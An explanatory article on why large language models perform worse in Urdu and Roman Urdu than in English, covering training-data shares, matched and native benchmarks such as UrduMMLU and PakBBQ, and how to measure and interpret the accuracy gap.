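# Performance gaps between English and low-resource languages in large language models: Urdu and Roman Urdu

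## Urdu, Roman Urdu and models trained mostly on English

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, most of it English, and it usually answers questions less well in languages that are scarce in those collections. Urdu is one of these languages. More than 230 million people speak it, yet only about 3 in every 10,000 pages of Common Crawl, the free web archive behind many of these collections, are in Urdu. Urdu also has two written forms. Books, newspapers and schools use a script that came from Arabic by way of Persian, while many people use Latin letters in text messages and on social media, a form called Roman Urdu.

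### How a model learns from text

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, tends to split an Urdu word into more tokens than an English word.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a text corpus and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. The training procedure then compares this forecast with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that this token would have had a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The quantity that pretraining drives down is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

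$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss ($e^{L}$). It is 4 in this example, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

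Perplexity can serve as a test of Urdu grammar. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and measures how often a model gives the correct sentence the lower perplexity. In one pair, the correct sentence is *mujhe yeh blog post pasand aya* ("I liked this blog post"), and the incorrect one replaces *mujhe* ("to me") with *main* ("I"), because Urdu treats the person who likes something as a recipient. Meta's Llama 3 70B did best of the twenty models, averaging 94.73%, while the native speakers who checked the pairs averaged 96.10%. The perplexities within a pair are comparable because both sentences are in the same language and use the same tokenizer. The perplexities of an Urdu text and its English translation are harder to compare, since each is an average per token and the two texts contain different numbers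 of tokens.

Instruction tuning usually follows pretraining. It trains the model further on pairs of requests and good responses, so a model that could only continue text learns to answer questions.

### Urdu, its script and its neighbours

Urdu is the national language of Pakistan and one of the official languages of India. *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has more than 230 million speakers, and *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) puts the figure at 246 million. *CorIL* (2025), a paper on a translation corpus for Indian languages, counts only about 70 million native speakers. If these figures are roughly right, around seven in ten Urdu speakers learned it as a second language.

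Urdu script runs right to left, has about forty letters and no capitals, and normally leaves out short vowels. It keeps the spelling of Arabic words even where their sounds have merged in Urdu, so three letters stand for *s* and four for *z*.

Hindi is Urdu's closest relative. The two share their grammar and much of their everyday vocabulary, and their speakers can usually hold a conversation. Hindi text ought to help a model with Urdu, but Hindi uses Devanagari, which looks unrelated to the Urdu script and runs from left to right, so the words the two languages share look entirely different on the page. Dictation systems sometimes write Urdu in the wrong script. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested several systems on 20 Urdu clips each. The system from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, wrote 17 of them mostly in Devanagari even though the tester had selected Urdu, and Zoom's system wrote 19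 in Latin letters. The sample is small, and other systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, stayed in the Urdu script and failed on at most one clip.

Urdu has also borrowed many English words. The sentences in *UrBLiMP* include "blog post", "school" and "governor", written in Urdu script and now ordinary Urdu. There is no sharp line between such borrowing and code-mixing, in which a speaker uses words from both languages in one sentence. Code-mixing is common enough that *UrduSpeech* (2026), a 156-hour corpus with about 3,000 speakers, was designed with Urdu-English switching in mind.

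### Roman Urdu

Roman Urdu spread because early computers and phones had English keyboards and no support for the Urdu script, as Butt, Varanasi and Neumann (2025) explain in *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models*. Although that obstacle has mostly gone, people still use Roman Urdu on social media, in text messages, on shopping sites and in some online news, and Pakistani advertisers and film producers put it on posters. It also suits people who speak Urdu but cannot read its script, such as children of emigrants.

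Roman Urdu has no standard spelling. Librarians use formal systems for writing Urdu in Latin letters, but these need accents and special characters that people rarely type on a phone. Ordinary writers use the 26 English letters and spell words as they sound. Butt and colleagues note that the word for "what" can appear as "kya", "kia" or "keeya". Roman-Urdu-Parl, a large collection of sentences in both scripts, includes over 4 million sentence pairs created by varying the Roman spelling of 5,000 frequent words.

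Converting between Urdu script and Roman Urdu requires guessing the intended word, because each form omits information that the other keeps. People writing Roman Urdu type *s* for any of the three Urdu letters with that sound, so the Latin letters alone don't determine the Urdu spelling. Urdu script spells *kya* ("what") and *kiya* ("did") identically because it leaves out the short *i*, while careful Roman spelling distinguishes them. Roman Urdu also looks much like Hindi in Latin letters. A program that sorts web pages by language can easily tell Urdu script from Devanagari, but it has only a few differences in vocabulary to separate the romanized forms.

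### What "low-resource" means

Researchers in language technology use the label "low-resource" freely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the field's main archive and found the label, or a similar one, in 4,789. Those papers apply it to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion.

Massoud and Ahmadi instead propose a score from 0 to 100 that combines a language's presence in text corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and collections of translated sentences. Across the languages with known populations, the rank correlation between this score and the number of speakers is only 0.456. Malay, with roughly 250 million speakers by their figures, has a low score of 24.12, partly because researchers file most data from the Malay family under Indonesian. Basque and Welsh score far higher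 than their small populations would suggest because institutions and volunteers have worked on them. Massoud and Ahmadi acknowledge as a weakness that a language gets the same credit for being in a corpus whether the corpus holds a thousand pages of it or a billion.

The amount of text matters most for a model that learns from raw text. A low-resource language here is one with little usable digital text relative to English, however many speakers it has. Russian has 253.4 million speakers, only slightly more than Urdu, according to Ethnologue's 2025 ranking as reported by the Indian newspaper Patrika (2026). But *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) lists 6.4 trillion bytes of Russian text and 21.4 billion bytes of Urdu text in FineWeb-2, a public web corpus cleaned for pretraining in languages other than English. Russian therefore has about 300 times as much text as Urdu, and the encoding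 does not explain the difference, since Cyrillic and Urdu letters both take two bytes.

The label "low-resource" is also relative. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) calls Urdu relatively resource-rich beside Sindhi, Pashto and Pakistani Punjabi. Some languages called low-resource have plenty of raw text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that Persian, with 0.70% of Common Crawl's pages, lacks labelled data for particular tasks rather than text as such. Urdu's share of those pages is less than a twentieth of Persian's, so Urdu is short of both text and labelled data.

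### How much Urdu the models see

Many pretraining corpora begin as a filtered copy of Common Crawl, which uses an automatic detector to identify the languages of each HTML page and counts the page only under its primary language. A page that mixes Urdu and English is therefore counted under one language, and pages in Roman Urdu may not be counted as Urdu at all. The most recent English share, 40.58%, is from the July 2026 crawl, as reported in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares for Urdu and Hindi but does not name the crawl. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates language shares for the whole web and separately for the million most visited sites.

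Pretraining corpora often lack a published breakdown by language. Vaidya and colleagues found 28 models with some ability in Indian languages, but only 17 had any public information on their training data. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual models for analysing text, gives a complete breakdown.

| What the count covers | English | Hindi | Urdu | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
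| Common Crawl pages | 40.58% | 0.197% | 0.030% | *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (English), Vaidya and colleagues (Hindi, Urdu) |
| Pages on the whole web | 20.08% | 3.77% | 0.83% | OBDILCI |
| Pages on the million most visited sites | 21.77% | 0.75% | 0.20% | OBDILCI |
| Text in FineWeb-2 | outside its scope | 129.9 GB | 21.4 GB | *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* |
| Tokens in MrBERT's pretraining corpus | 67.4% | none | none | *MrBERT* |

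The estimates for Urdu differ by a factor of almost thirty. Part of the difference probably comes from what each count samples. Urdu's share falls from 0.83% to 0.20% when OBDILCI counts only popular sites, which suggests that much of the Urdu web is on sites with few visitors that a crawler with limited capacity is less likely to reach. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. The Common Crawl figure is more useful for judging what a model was trained on, because text the crawler missed rarely reaches the training corpus.

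By that figure, there are roughly 1,400 English pages for each Urdu page. English has about 1.5 billion speakers, six or seven times as many as Urdu, so it has about 200 times as many pages per speaker. The English and Urdu figures come from different crawls, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Hindi has between six and seven times Urdu's share of pages. In FineWeb-2, it has about six times as much text as Urdu when measured in bytes, but only about four times as much when measured in letters, because Devanagari letters take three bytes each. Urdu has more Wikipedia articles than Hindi, with 0.336% of the total against 0.256% by the count of Vaidya and colleagues. However, an article count ignores length, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of any pretraining corpus.

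The still-cited figure of about 90% English training data describes Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. *UrduLM* (Naqvi, Sajid and colleagues, 2026) still uses Llama 2 as its example of a contemporary model. MrBERT's corpus is two thirds English (4.12 trillion of 6.11 trillion tokens), but the rest is other European languages, program code and mathematics. It includes 191 million tokens of Occitan, a minority language of southern France, and no Urdu. The listed rows add up to the total, so there is no unlisted remainder that could contain Urdu. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, officially supports seven languages besides English, and Hindi is the only one from South Asia. The makers of the strongest current models mostly don't disclose their language mix, so outsiders can't tell how much Urdu the training data contains.

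Urdu text is scarce even when researchers collect it from many sources. Naqvi and colleagues gathered 33 GB from websites, scanned books and English text machine-translated into Urdu, which they estimate at 5 or 6 billion tokens. MrBERT's English training text is about 700 to 800 times larger.

The loss formula shows what such proportions do during pretraining. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, it is also an average over languages, in which each language counts by its share of the tokens:

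$$L = \sum_{\ell} s_\ell L_\ell$$

where $s_\ell$ is the share of language $\ell$ and $L_\ell$ the loss on its text. Suppose English makes up 67% of the tokens and Urdu 0.03%. If the loss on Urdu falls by a whole point, which is an enormous improvement, the total falls by 0.0003. An improvement of 0.00045 on English does the same. The training procedure has almost nothing to gain from Urdu as such. What Urdu does gain comes largely from cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that results from training on another, and for that reason accuracy does not fall in step with a language's share. Vaidya and colleagues rank Urdu among the Indian languages that models handle relatively well, although it has less than a sixth of Hindi's pages.

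### The performance gap

The performance gap is the difference in accuracy on the same task between English and the other language:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{English}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Urdu}}$$

The performance gap is the English score minus the Urdu score, in percentage points. A model that answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 65% of the same questions in Urdu has a gap of 15 points. Roman Urdu has a separate gap, measured with the same questions in Urdu written in Latin letters, which may be larger or smaller than the gap for Urdu script. A gap near zero indicates good performance in Urdu only if the English score is high, because a model that guesses in both languages also has a gap near zero.

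Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 90.23% of the 26,389 questions in UrduMMLU correctly, the best result of the 30 models that Tabassum and colleagues tested. The questions come from Pakistani school examinations and Urdu quiz sites and have no English version, so the score measures the model's performance in Urdu but not the gap between its Urdu and English performance on the same task.

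## Measuring the gap between English and Urdu

A matched test contains the same questions in English and Urdu, so it measures the gap directly. Most matched tests are translated from English. A native benchmark consists of questions originally written in Urdu, like those in UrduMMLU or the grammar pairs in UrBLiMP. It can cover topics that English tests leave out, such as Urdu poetry or Pakistani civics, but it can't measure the gap without an English version.

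In a matched test, a clumsy or wrong Urdu translation can lower the model's score and make the gap look larger than it is. The questions also reflect English-language schooling, so a small gap shows only that a model can answer that sort of question in Urdu. A low score on a native Urdu benchmark could come from weak Urdu, missing knowledge of Pakistan or hard questions.

Matching also makes the gap more precise. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both languages and gets 800 right in English and 650 right in Urdu. Questions with the same outcome in both languages have no effect on the difference. What matters is the number that the model gets right only in English, $b$, and only in Urdu, $c$. With $n$ questions,

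$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where the standard error estimates how much the gap would vary from one sample of questions to another. If $b$ is 200 and $c$ is 50, the gap is 15 points with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions with the same scores would give a standard error of 2.0 points. The 50 questions that the model gets right only in Urdu are worth reading too, because they show how much its answers vary for reasons other than a weakness in Urdu.

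### Results from matched tests

*PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) gave six models the same questions in English and Urdu. It is a Pakistani version of BBQ, an American test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes. Each question comes with a short context and three possible answers, one of which is that the context doesn't settle the matter. That answer is correct when the context is vague. The researchers kept the BBQ scenarios that made sense in Pakistan, changed the names or groups in others, and wrote new ones about matters such as sect and region. A program then filled in the resulting 214 templates to make 17,180 question-and-answer pairs.

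Google Translate produced the Urdu version. The researchers had also tried Meta's SeamlessM4T and Google's Gemma 3, but these often distorted the meaning, for example by turning "dark-skinned" into the Urdu word for "darkness". Each model answered every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and the researchers scored the majority answer.

| Model | English | Urdu | Gap | Gap on scenarios translated from BBQ | Gap on new Pakistani scenarios |
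|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80% | 72% | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 75% | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 75% | 7 | 10 | −13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 67% | 18 | 24 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 88% | 69% | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 81% | 3 | 5 | −4 |

Hashmat and colleagues describe the gap as 7 to 17 points, but the gaps in their own scores range from 3 to 19 points, with a mean of about 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite are at opposite ends of that range, even though they are from the same company and generation, so the gap measured on one model is a poor guide to the gap on another.

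The gap also depends on where the questions came from. It averages 13 points on scenarios translated from BBQ and zero on the new Pakistani ones, which cover subjects including sects and regions and on which the models averaged only 59% in both languages. Eleven of the 86 new templates test levels of formality that English lacks, so the researchers wrote the "English" versions of these in Roman Urdu.

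The instructions for the Urdu questions were also in Urdu, and they asked the model to reply with Urdu letters in place of A, B and C. The measured gap therefore includes any trouble the models had with the instructions or the reply format. The effective sample is also smaller than 17,180 questions, because each template produced about 80 closely similar questions on average. An awkward translation of one scenario is likely to recur in dozens of questions.

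An earlier comparison found a gap of similar size. Hashmat and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kazi, Rahim and Khoja in which GPT-4 scored 89.1% in English and 76.4% in Urdu on reading-comprehension questions. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The paper used separate question sets for the two languages, so differences between the questions may explain some of the 12.7-point gap.

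Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) took more care over translation in *UrduBench*, which translates four English reasoning tests: MGSM (250 school maths word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems), CommonSenseQA (1,140 questions about everyday life) and OpenBookQA (500 questions on basic science). Four systems translated each question separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compared the four versions with the English and either chose the best or combined them. A program then flagged faults such as missing options and leftover English, and native Urdu speakers chose the final wording.

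The researchers also translated each multiple-choice question together with its options. One OpenBookQA question begins "The sun is responsible for" and has endings such as "children growing up and getting old". A system that translates the ending alone may turn it into a complete Urdu sentence, "children are growing up and getting old", which no longer fits the beginning. A test full of such questions would make the models look worse at Urdu than they are.

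Every question in UrduBench has an English original, so the benchmark could be used to compare models on the same questions in both languages. Its main results cover only Urdu, however, so they don't measure the gap. Shafique and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. The best, Google's Gemma 3 12B, averaged 59.4% over the four tests, with 80.8% on MGSM and 37.4% on OpenBookQA.

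Measuring the gap would require running the same models on the English originals with the same prompts. Using English scores from elsewhere would be risky because the prompt can matter as much as the language. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, for example, scored 8.0% on MGSM when it answered directly and 33.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. In Shafique and colleagues' table, eight of the 23 models scored lower on MGSM with written reasoning, and many of the other changes are within the margin of error, although the paper describes written reasoning as a substantial help to nearly all the models.

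A model can also do well on a translated knowledge test and still miss grammatical errors that any native speaker would notice. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests grammar directly, with sentences that linguists wrote to be tricky. The best of more than 50 models reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the right labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores are low partly by design, because the test includes a sentence only if at least two of five trial models misjudged it.

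Burkert and colleagues also had each model translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, and compared the result with the original. This tests every language on the same content without needing a good human translation into each. Its weakness is that a model can produce good English from a poor intermediate translation. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Urdu was not tested, but its share of 0.030% falls between those of Icelandic (0.038%) and Kyrgyz (0.013%). I would expect it to do fairly badly on that basis, but the correlation can't replace an actual Urdu score.

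### UrduMMLU

UrduMMLU instead starts from what Pakistani pupils learn in Urdu. It covers 26 subjects, from chemistry to Islamic studies, and all its questions have four options. Quiz sites supplied 13,630 of the questions, along with the answers, and examination papers for grades 9 to 12 supplied the other 12,759. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the pages with Urdu multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Flash copied the text.

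The examination papers had no answer keys, so Tabassum and colleagues recruited 17 annotators, 16 of them native Urdu speakers. Two annotators answered each question independently and could look facts up online. A question stayed in the test only if both chose the same answer and neither had marked it as faulty or uncertain. Of 17,565 questions, 14,459 passed, and removing duplicates reduced the number further. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable, but it probably also makes the test somewhat easier, because questions on which two informed people disagree are often hard.

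The researchers gave the 30 models the questions without any worked examples. The table shows a selection of the results with instructions in Urdu.

| Model | All questions | Science and maths | Humanities | Urdu literature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.45% | 97.75% | 85.49% | 80.76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.81% | 97.09% | 74.57% | 64.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.32% | 97.40% | 74.29% | 65.86% |
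| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.07% | 96.26% | 72.87% | 62.13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.33% | 97.36% | 67.30% | 54.62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.49% | 93.86% | 63.38% | 51.41% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57.08% | 71.37% | 45.86% | 39.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.91% | 46.49% | 37.71% | 32.09% |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 85%. Most of the difference between the leading models is in the humanities, which include Urdu literature, Urdu language and grammar, and Islamic studies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 97.4% in science but 67.3% in the humanities, a drop of 30 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped only 12 points.

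Urdu literature accounts for much of that drop. It makes up 5,859 of the 10,982 humanities questions, and it was the hardest of the main Urdu-centred subjects for nearly all the capable models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 91.6% in Islamic studies and 78.3% in Urdu grammar. Without the literature questions, its humanities score would be about 82%.

The leading models' science scores show that they can read Urdu, but not why their humanities scores are so much lower. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that models see less of this material in training, but note that harder questions, different sources or errors in the answer key could also cause the drop, and that their design can't separate these explanations. Testing the same models in English would help. If they also scored 30 points lower on English poetry than on school science, the drop would have more to do with literature than with Urdu.

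The overall score of a native benchmark also depends on its mix of subjects. Tabassum and colleagues set aside 8,946 science and social-science questions to bring the test closer to the school curriculum, which raised the share of humanities questions from 28.5% to 41.6%. If I apply DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores in each area to the original mix, its total is about 85% instead of 81%. Neither total is more correct, but a difference of a few points between two native benchmarks could come from their subject mix alone.

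Tabassum and colleagues ran each model on Urdu questions twice, once with English instructions and once with Urdu instructions. For most models that reliably followed the answer format, the score changed by less than one point. With Urdu instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.22 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 1.12, and GPT-5.4 gained 3.38, the largest gain in a fair comparison. Qwen3.6-35B gained 5.75, but its reasoning mode was on only for the Urdu instructions, so the researchers left it out of their conclusions. These figures measure the effect of the instruction language, not the performance gap between English and Urdu.

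Adding five solved questions to the prompt helped a little more, raising the average score of four smaller models by 2.67 points with English instructions and 2.36 with Urdu ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had scored more than two points lower with Urdu instructions than with English ones, but the five examples eliminated that difference. This suggests that the model had lost points by misunderstanding the Urdu instructions, although a single model is weak evidence.

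UrduMMLU leaves out Indian Urdu and code-mixing, and a single website, Ustad 360, supplied 41.9% of its questions. The questions from quiz sites were also online, with their answers, before the test existed, so some models may have been trained on them. Burkert and colleagues keep their own test items private for this reason. The same problem could also affect matched tests unevenly, because the famous English tests have been on the web for years and their Urdu translations have not. Memorised answers would therefore tend to raise the English score and widen the gap.

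### Comparing a native benchmark with a translated one

MMLU-ProX is the closest translated counterpart to UrduMMLU. Xuan and colleagues created it in 2025 by using language models to translate MMLU-Pro, a difficult English knowledge test, into other languages, and experts reviewed the translations. Tabassum and colleagues compared five models on the nine subjects that both tests cover, using 6,962 questions from UrduMMLU and 1,329 from the Urdu version of MMLU-ProX. They cut each MMLU-ProX question to four options by keeping the right answer and three randomly chosen wrong ones, and averaged the scores over five such random selections.

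| Model | UrduMMLU, average of nine subjects | MMLU-ProX in Urdu, same subjects | Difference | Difference in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 83.5% | +8.0 | +25.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, reasoning on | 94.3% | 90.9% | +3.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.7% | 81.8% | +6.9 | +27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 40.8% | +8.4 | +12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 34.9% | +4.1 | +6.9 |

All five models did better on the native questions. This doesn't show that translation makes questions harder, because the two tests contain different questions, written for different pupils. Tabassum and colleagues warn that the comparison is only descriptive. The median question is 39 characters long in UrduMMLU and 112 in MMLU-ProX. In economics, however, the three larger models did better on the translated test, by 1.6 to 4.4 points.

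The maths results suggest that difficulty explains a good part of the difference between the two tests. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B scored more than 25 points lower on the translated maths questions in MMLU-ProX than on the maths questions in UrduMMLU, but Qwen3.6-35B, which reasoned before answering, scored 96.9% on both. Reasoning would not have helped if bad translation had made the questions unanswerable. It is more likely that the MMLU-ProX questions need several steps of working and the UrduMMLU questions often don't.

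The same caution applies to subtracting a native Urdu score from an English one. The difference between a model's 81% on UrduMMLU and its score on the English MMLU-Pro would reflect both the language and the difficulty of the questions. A usable measure of the gap would need either the English and Urdu versions of MMLU-ProX or a careful English translation of the UrduMMLU questions that can be translated. The science questions probably can be, but a question about the metre of an Urdu couplet cannot, or would at least become a different question.

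### Answers that nobody can read

A model sometimes responds without giving an answer. In the UrduMMLU runs, some models repeated one word dozens of times, copied out the instructions, or asked the user to clarify the question. Tabassum and colleagues count all of these as wrong and report the invalid-output rate separately. If $v$ is the invalid-output rate, the two possible accuracies are related as follows:

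$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{all}} = (1-v)\times\text{accuracy}_{\text{readable}}$$

Counting invalid outputs as wrong can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. With Urdu instructions, BLOOMZ-3B, a small open multilingual model, gave invalid outputs for 74.2% of 26,389 questions, leaving about 6,800 valid answers. About 1,950 of these were correct, which is 28.66% of the valid answers but about 7.4% of all questions ($0.258 \times 0.2866$).

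With English instructions, only 6.5% of the model's outputs were invalid, and its accuracy over all questions was 28.72%. With Urdu instructions, its accuracy was 21 points lower, but nearly all of that drop came from failures to produce an answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. Among valid answers, accuracy was about 31% with English instructions and 29% with Urdu ones.

Invalid outputs can also create a gap where there is no difference in knowledge. Suppose a model gets 80% of its readable answers right in both languages, but 10% of its Urdu outputs are invalid and none of its English ones are. Over all questions, it scores 80% in English and 72% in Urdu, a gap of 8 points. I think it is more honest to report accuracy over all questions, since a user who gets no answer has not been helped, and to give the invalid-output rate for each language alongside it. Leaving out invalid outputs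 would favor the models that produce the most of them, including the Urdu-tuned Alif and Qalb, whose invalid-output rates exceeded 11% with Urdu instructions.

The method used to read the answers also matters. In Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, a program looks for "yes" or "no" at the start of each response, and Claude Haiku 4.5 interprets those the program can't classify. Fewer than 2% of responses needed this second step, and fewer than 0.03% remained unclassifiable. The researchers also found that instructions in the language under test led to more unreadable answers than instructions in English. This matches the pattern among the weaker models in UrduMMLU and is a reason to keep the answer format identical in both languages.

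### Correcting for guesses

On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing will still be right about a quarter of the time. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With $m$ options, its expected accuracy is $p = K + (1-K)/m$. Solving for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

which for four options is $(p - 0.25)/0.75$. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 81.33% on UrduMMLU becomes 75.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's 43.91% becomes 25.2%. Tabassum and colleagues apply the same formula to their annotators, who chose the same answer on 89.98% of the questions that neither had set aside. After the correction for chance, their agreement is 86.63%.

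The correction always widens a gap. On a four-option test, scores of 80% in English and 65% in Urdu become 73.3% and 53.3%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 20. The increase is always a third with four options and half with three. PakBBQ has three options, so its average gap of about 10 points would become about 15. Comparisons between tests with different numbers of options should use the corrected gaps.

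The formula's assumption of blind guessing is crude. A model that rules out two options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, and its corrected score will be the same as if it knew a third of the answers. A tendency to always choose the same letter matters less in UrduMMLU, because the correct answers are spread almost evenly across A, B, C and D.

The formula works only for readable answers, because an empty response can't be right by luck. Applying it to BLOOMZ-3B's overall accuracy of 7.40% gives a meaningless minus 23%. Applying it to the readable answers gives $(0.2866 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 4.9%. Only 25.8% of the questions had readable answers, so the model answered about 1.3% of the whole test correctly without guessing.

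All 23 models in UrduBench scored between 26.6% and 37.4% on OpenBookQA, which has four options per question. Shafique and colleagues take this narrow spread as a sign that knowledge questions transfer to Urdu more robustly than maths does. After the correction, the scores range from 2% to 17%, so it seems more likely that the spread was narrow because most of the models were close to guessing.

In Urdu, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 69.2% of MATH-500 problems but scored 19.4% on CommonSenseQA, just below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model that can solve those math problems can presumably read a simple question about daily life. The CommonSenseQA prompt asked for an answer without written reasoning, which may work very badly for a model trained to reason first. Running the English version with the same prompt would show whether the prompt or the Urdu caused the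 low score.

### The newest models

The UrduMMLU results cover models available by about May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. A search in December 2026 found no Urdu score for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has no section on languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, includes two multilingual tests, Global-MMLU (a translated version of the English MMLU) and MILU (exam questions in Indian languages). Anthropic also notes there that the model's output quality varies by language.

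The newest models would probably beat Gemini 3.5 Flash's 90% on UrduMMLU, but the remaining errors are concentrated in subjects such as Urdu literature, where more general ability may not help much. The gap between English and Urdu may be shrinking. Burkert and colleagues found that the disadvantage of low-resource languages in translation has narrowed with successive model releases, but they did not test Urdu.

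## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge a model cannot use in Urdu

A model may perform worse in Urdu than in English for several reasons. It may know too little Urdu grammar to follow the question, it may never have learned the answer in any language, or it may have learned the answer from English text but fail to use it when the question is in Urdu. More Urdu text of almost any kind should improve grammar, but learning a missing fact requires text that contains it, and a fact the model can use only in English calls for training that links the two languages.

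### Sorting the questions

The first step is a grammar test such as UrBLiMP, because it doesn't require knowledge of the world. A model that prefers the correct sentence in a pair only slightly more than half the time knows too little Urdu for its other Urdu scores to mean much. If it does well, the next step is to ask it the same questions in English and in Urdu and sort them by whether it answered correctly in each language. The table shows invented results for two models that each answered 400 four-option questions.

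| Outcome | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 232 | 214 | Knowledge the model can use in Urdu |
| Right only in English | 96 | 42 | Knowledge it can't use in Urdu, or a faulty translation |
| Right only in Urdu | 18 | 36 | Lucky guesses, or facts learned from Urdu text |
| Wrong in both | 54 | 108 | Missing knowledge |

Both models answered 250 Urdu questions correctly (62.5%), so the Urdu scores alone do not distinguish them. In English, Model A scored 82% and Model B 64%.

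Guessing puts some questions in the wrong row. Suppose a model can use its knowledge in both languages on $a$ questions, only in English on $b$, and has no answer to $c$, and that it guesses blindly whenever it has nothing to go on. With four options, the expected counts are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{right in both} &= a + \tfrac{b}{4} + \tfrac{c}{16} \\
\text{right only in English} &= \tfrac{3b}{4} + \tfrac{3c}{16} \\
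\text{right only in Urdu} &= \tfrac{3c}{16} \\
\text{wrong in both} &= \tfrac{9c}{16}
\end{aligned}$$

For Model A, the 18 questions it answered correctly only in Urdu give $c = 96$, and the other rows then give $b = 104$ and $a = 200$. Model A therefore has the answers to 304 questions in English but can't use about a third of them in Urdu. For Model B, $c$ is 192, $b$ is 8 and $a$ is 200. It lacks the answers to nearly half the questions, but almost all the answers it has in English are also available in Urdu.

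Real counts rarely fit this well. A quick check is the model's Urdu score on the questions it got wrong in English. Model A got 18 of those 72 right in Urdu, the 25% expected from guessing. A much higher share would suggest that the model had learned some facts from Urdu text, or that some of the English questions were faulty.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) summarizes the table with directional consistency, the share of questions a model answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in the other language. It is 71% for Model A (232 of 328) and 84% for Model B (214 of 256). Simple agreement between the two languages is a worse measure because it also gives Model B credit for the 108 questions it got wrong in both.

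Questions that a model answers correctly only in English need checking for translation errors before the failures are attributed to the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes even in the human translations of MGSM, the school maths test. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but in the German version every additional glass does, which changes the answer. The researchers retranslated a question whenever most of the strong models failed on it, which is a sensible rule for Urdu too.

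A model may also recall the right answer but give it in the wrong language. In *PolyFact* (2026), a comparison of training methods for recalling facts across languages, models sometimes gave the right answer in English to questions in other languages that use Latin letters. If a model did this in Urdu, a program that compares responses with an Urdu answer would mark it wrong, even though the model had recalled the fact. Evaluations should count such answers separately.

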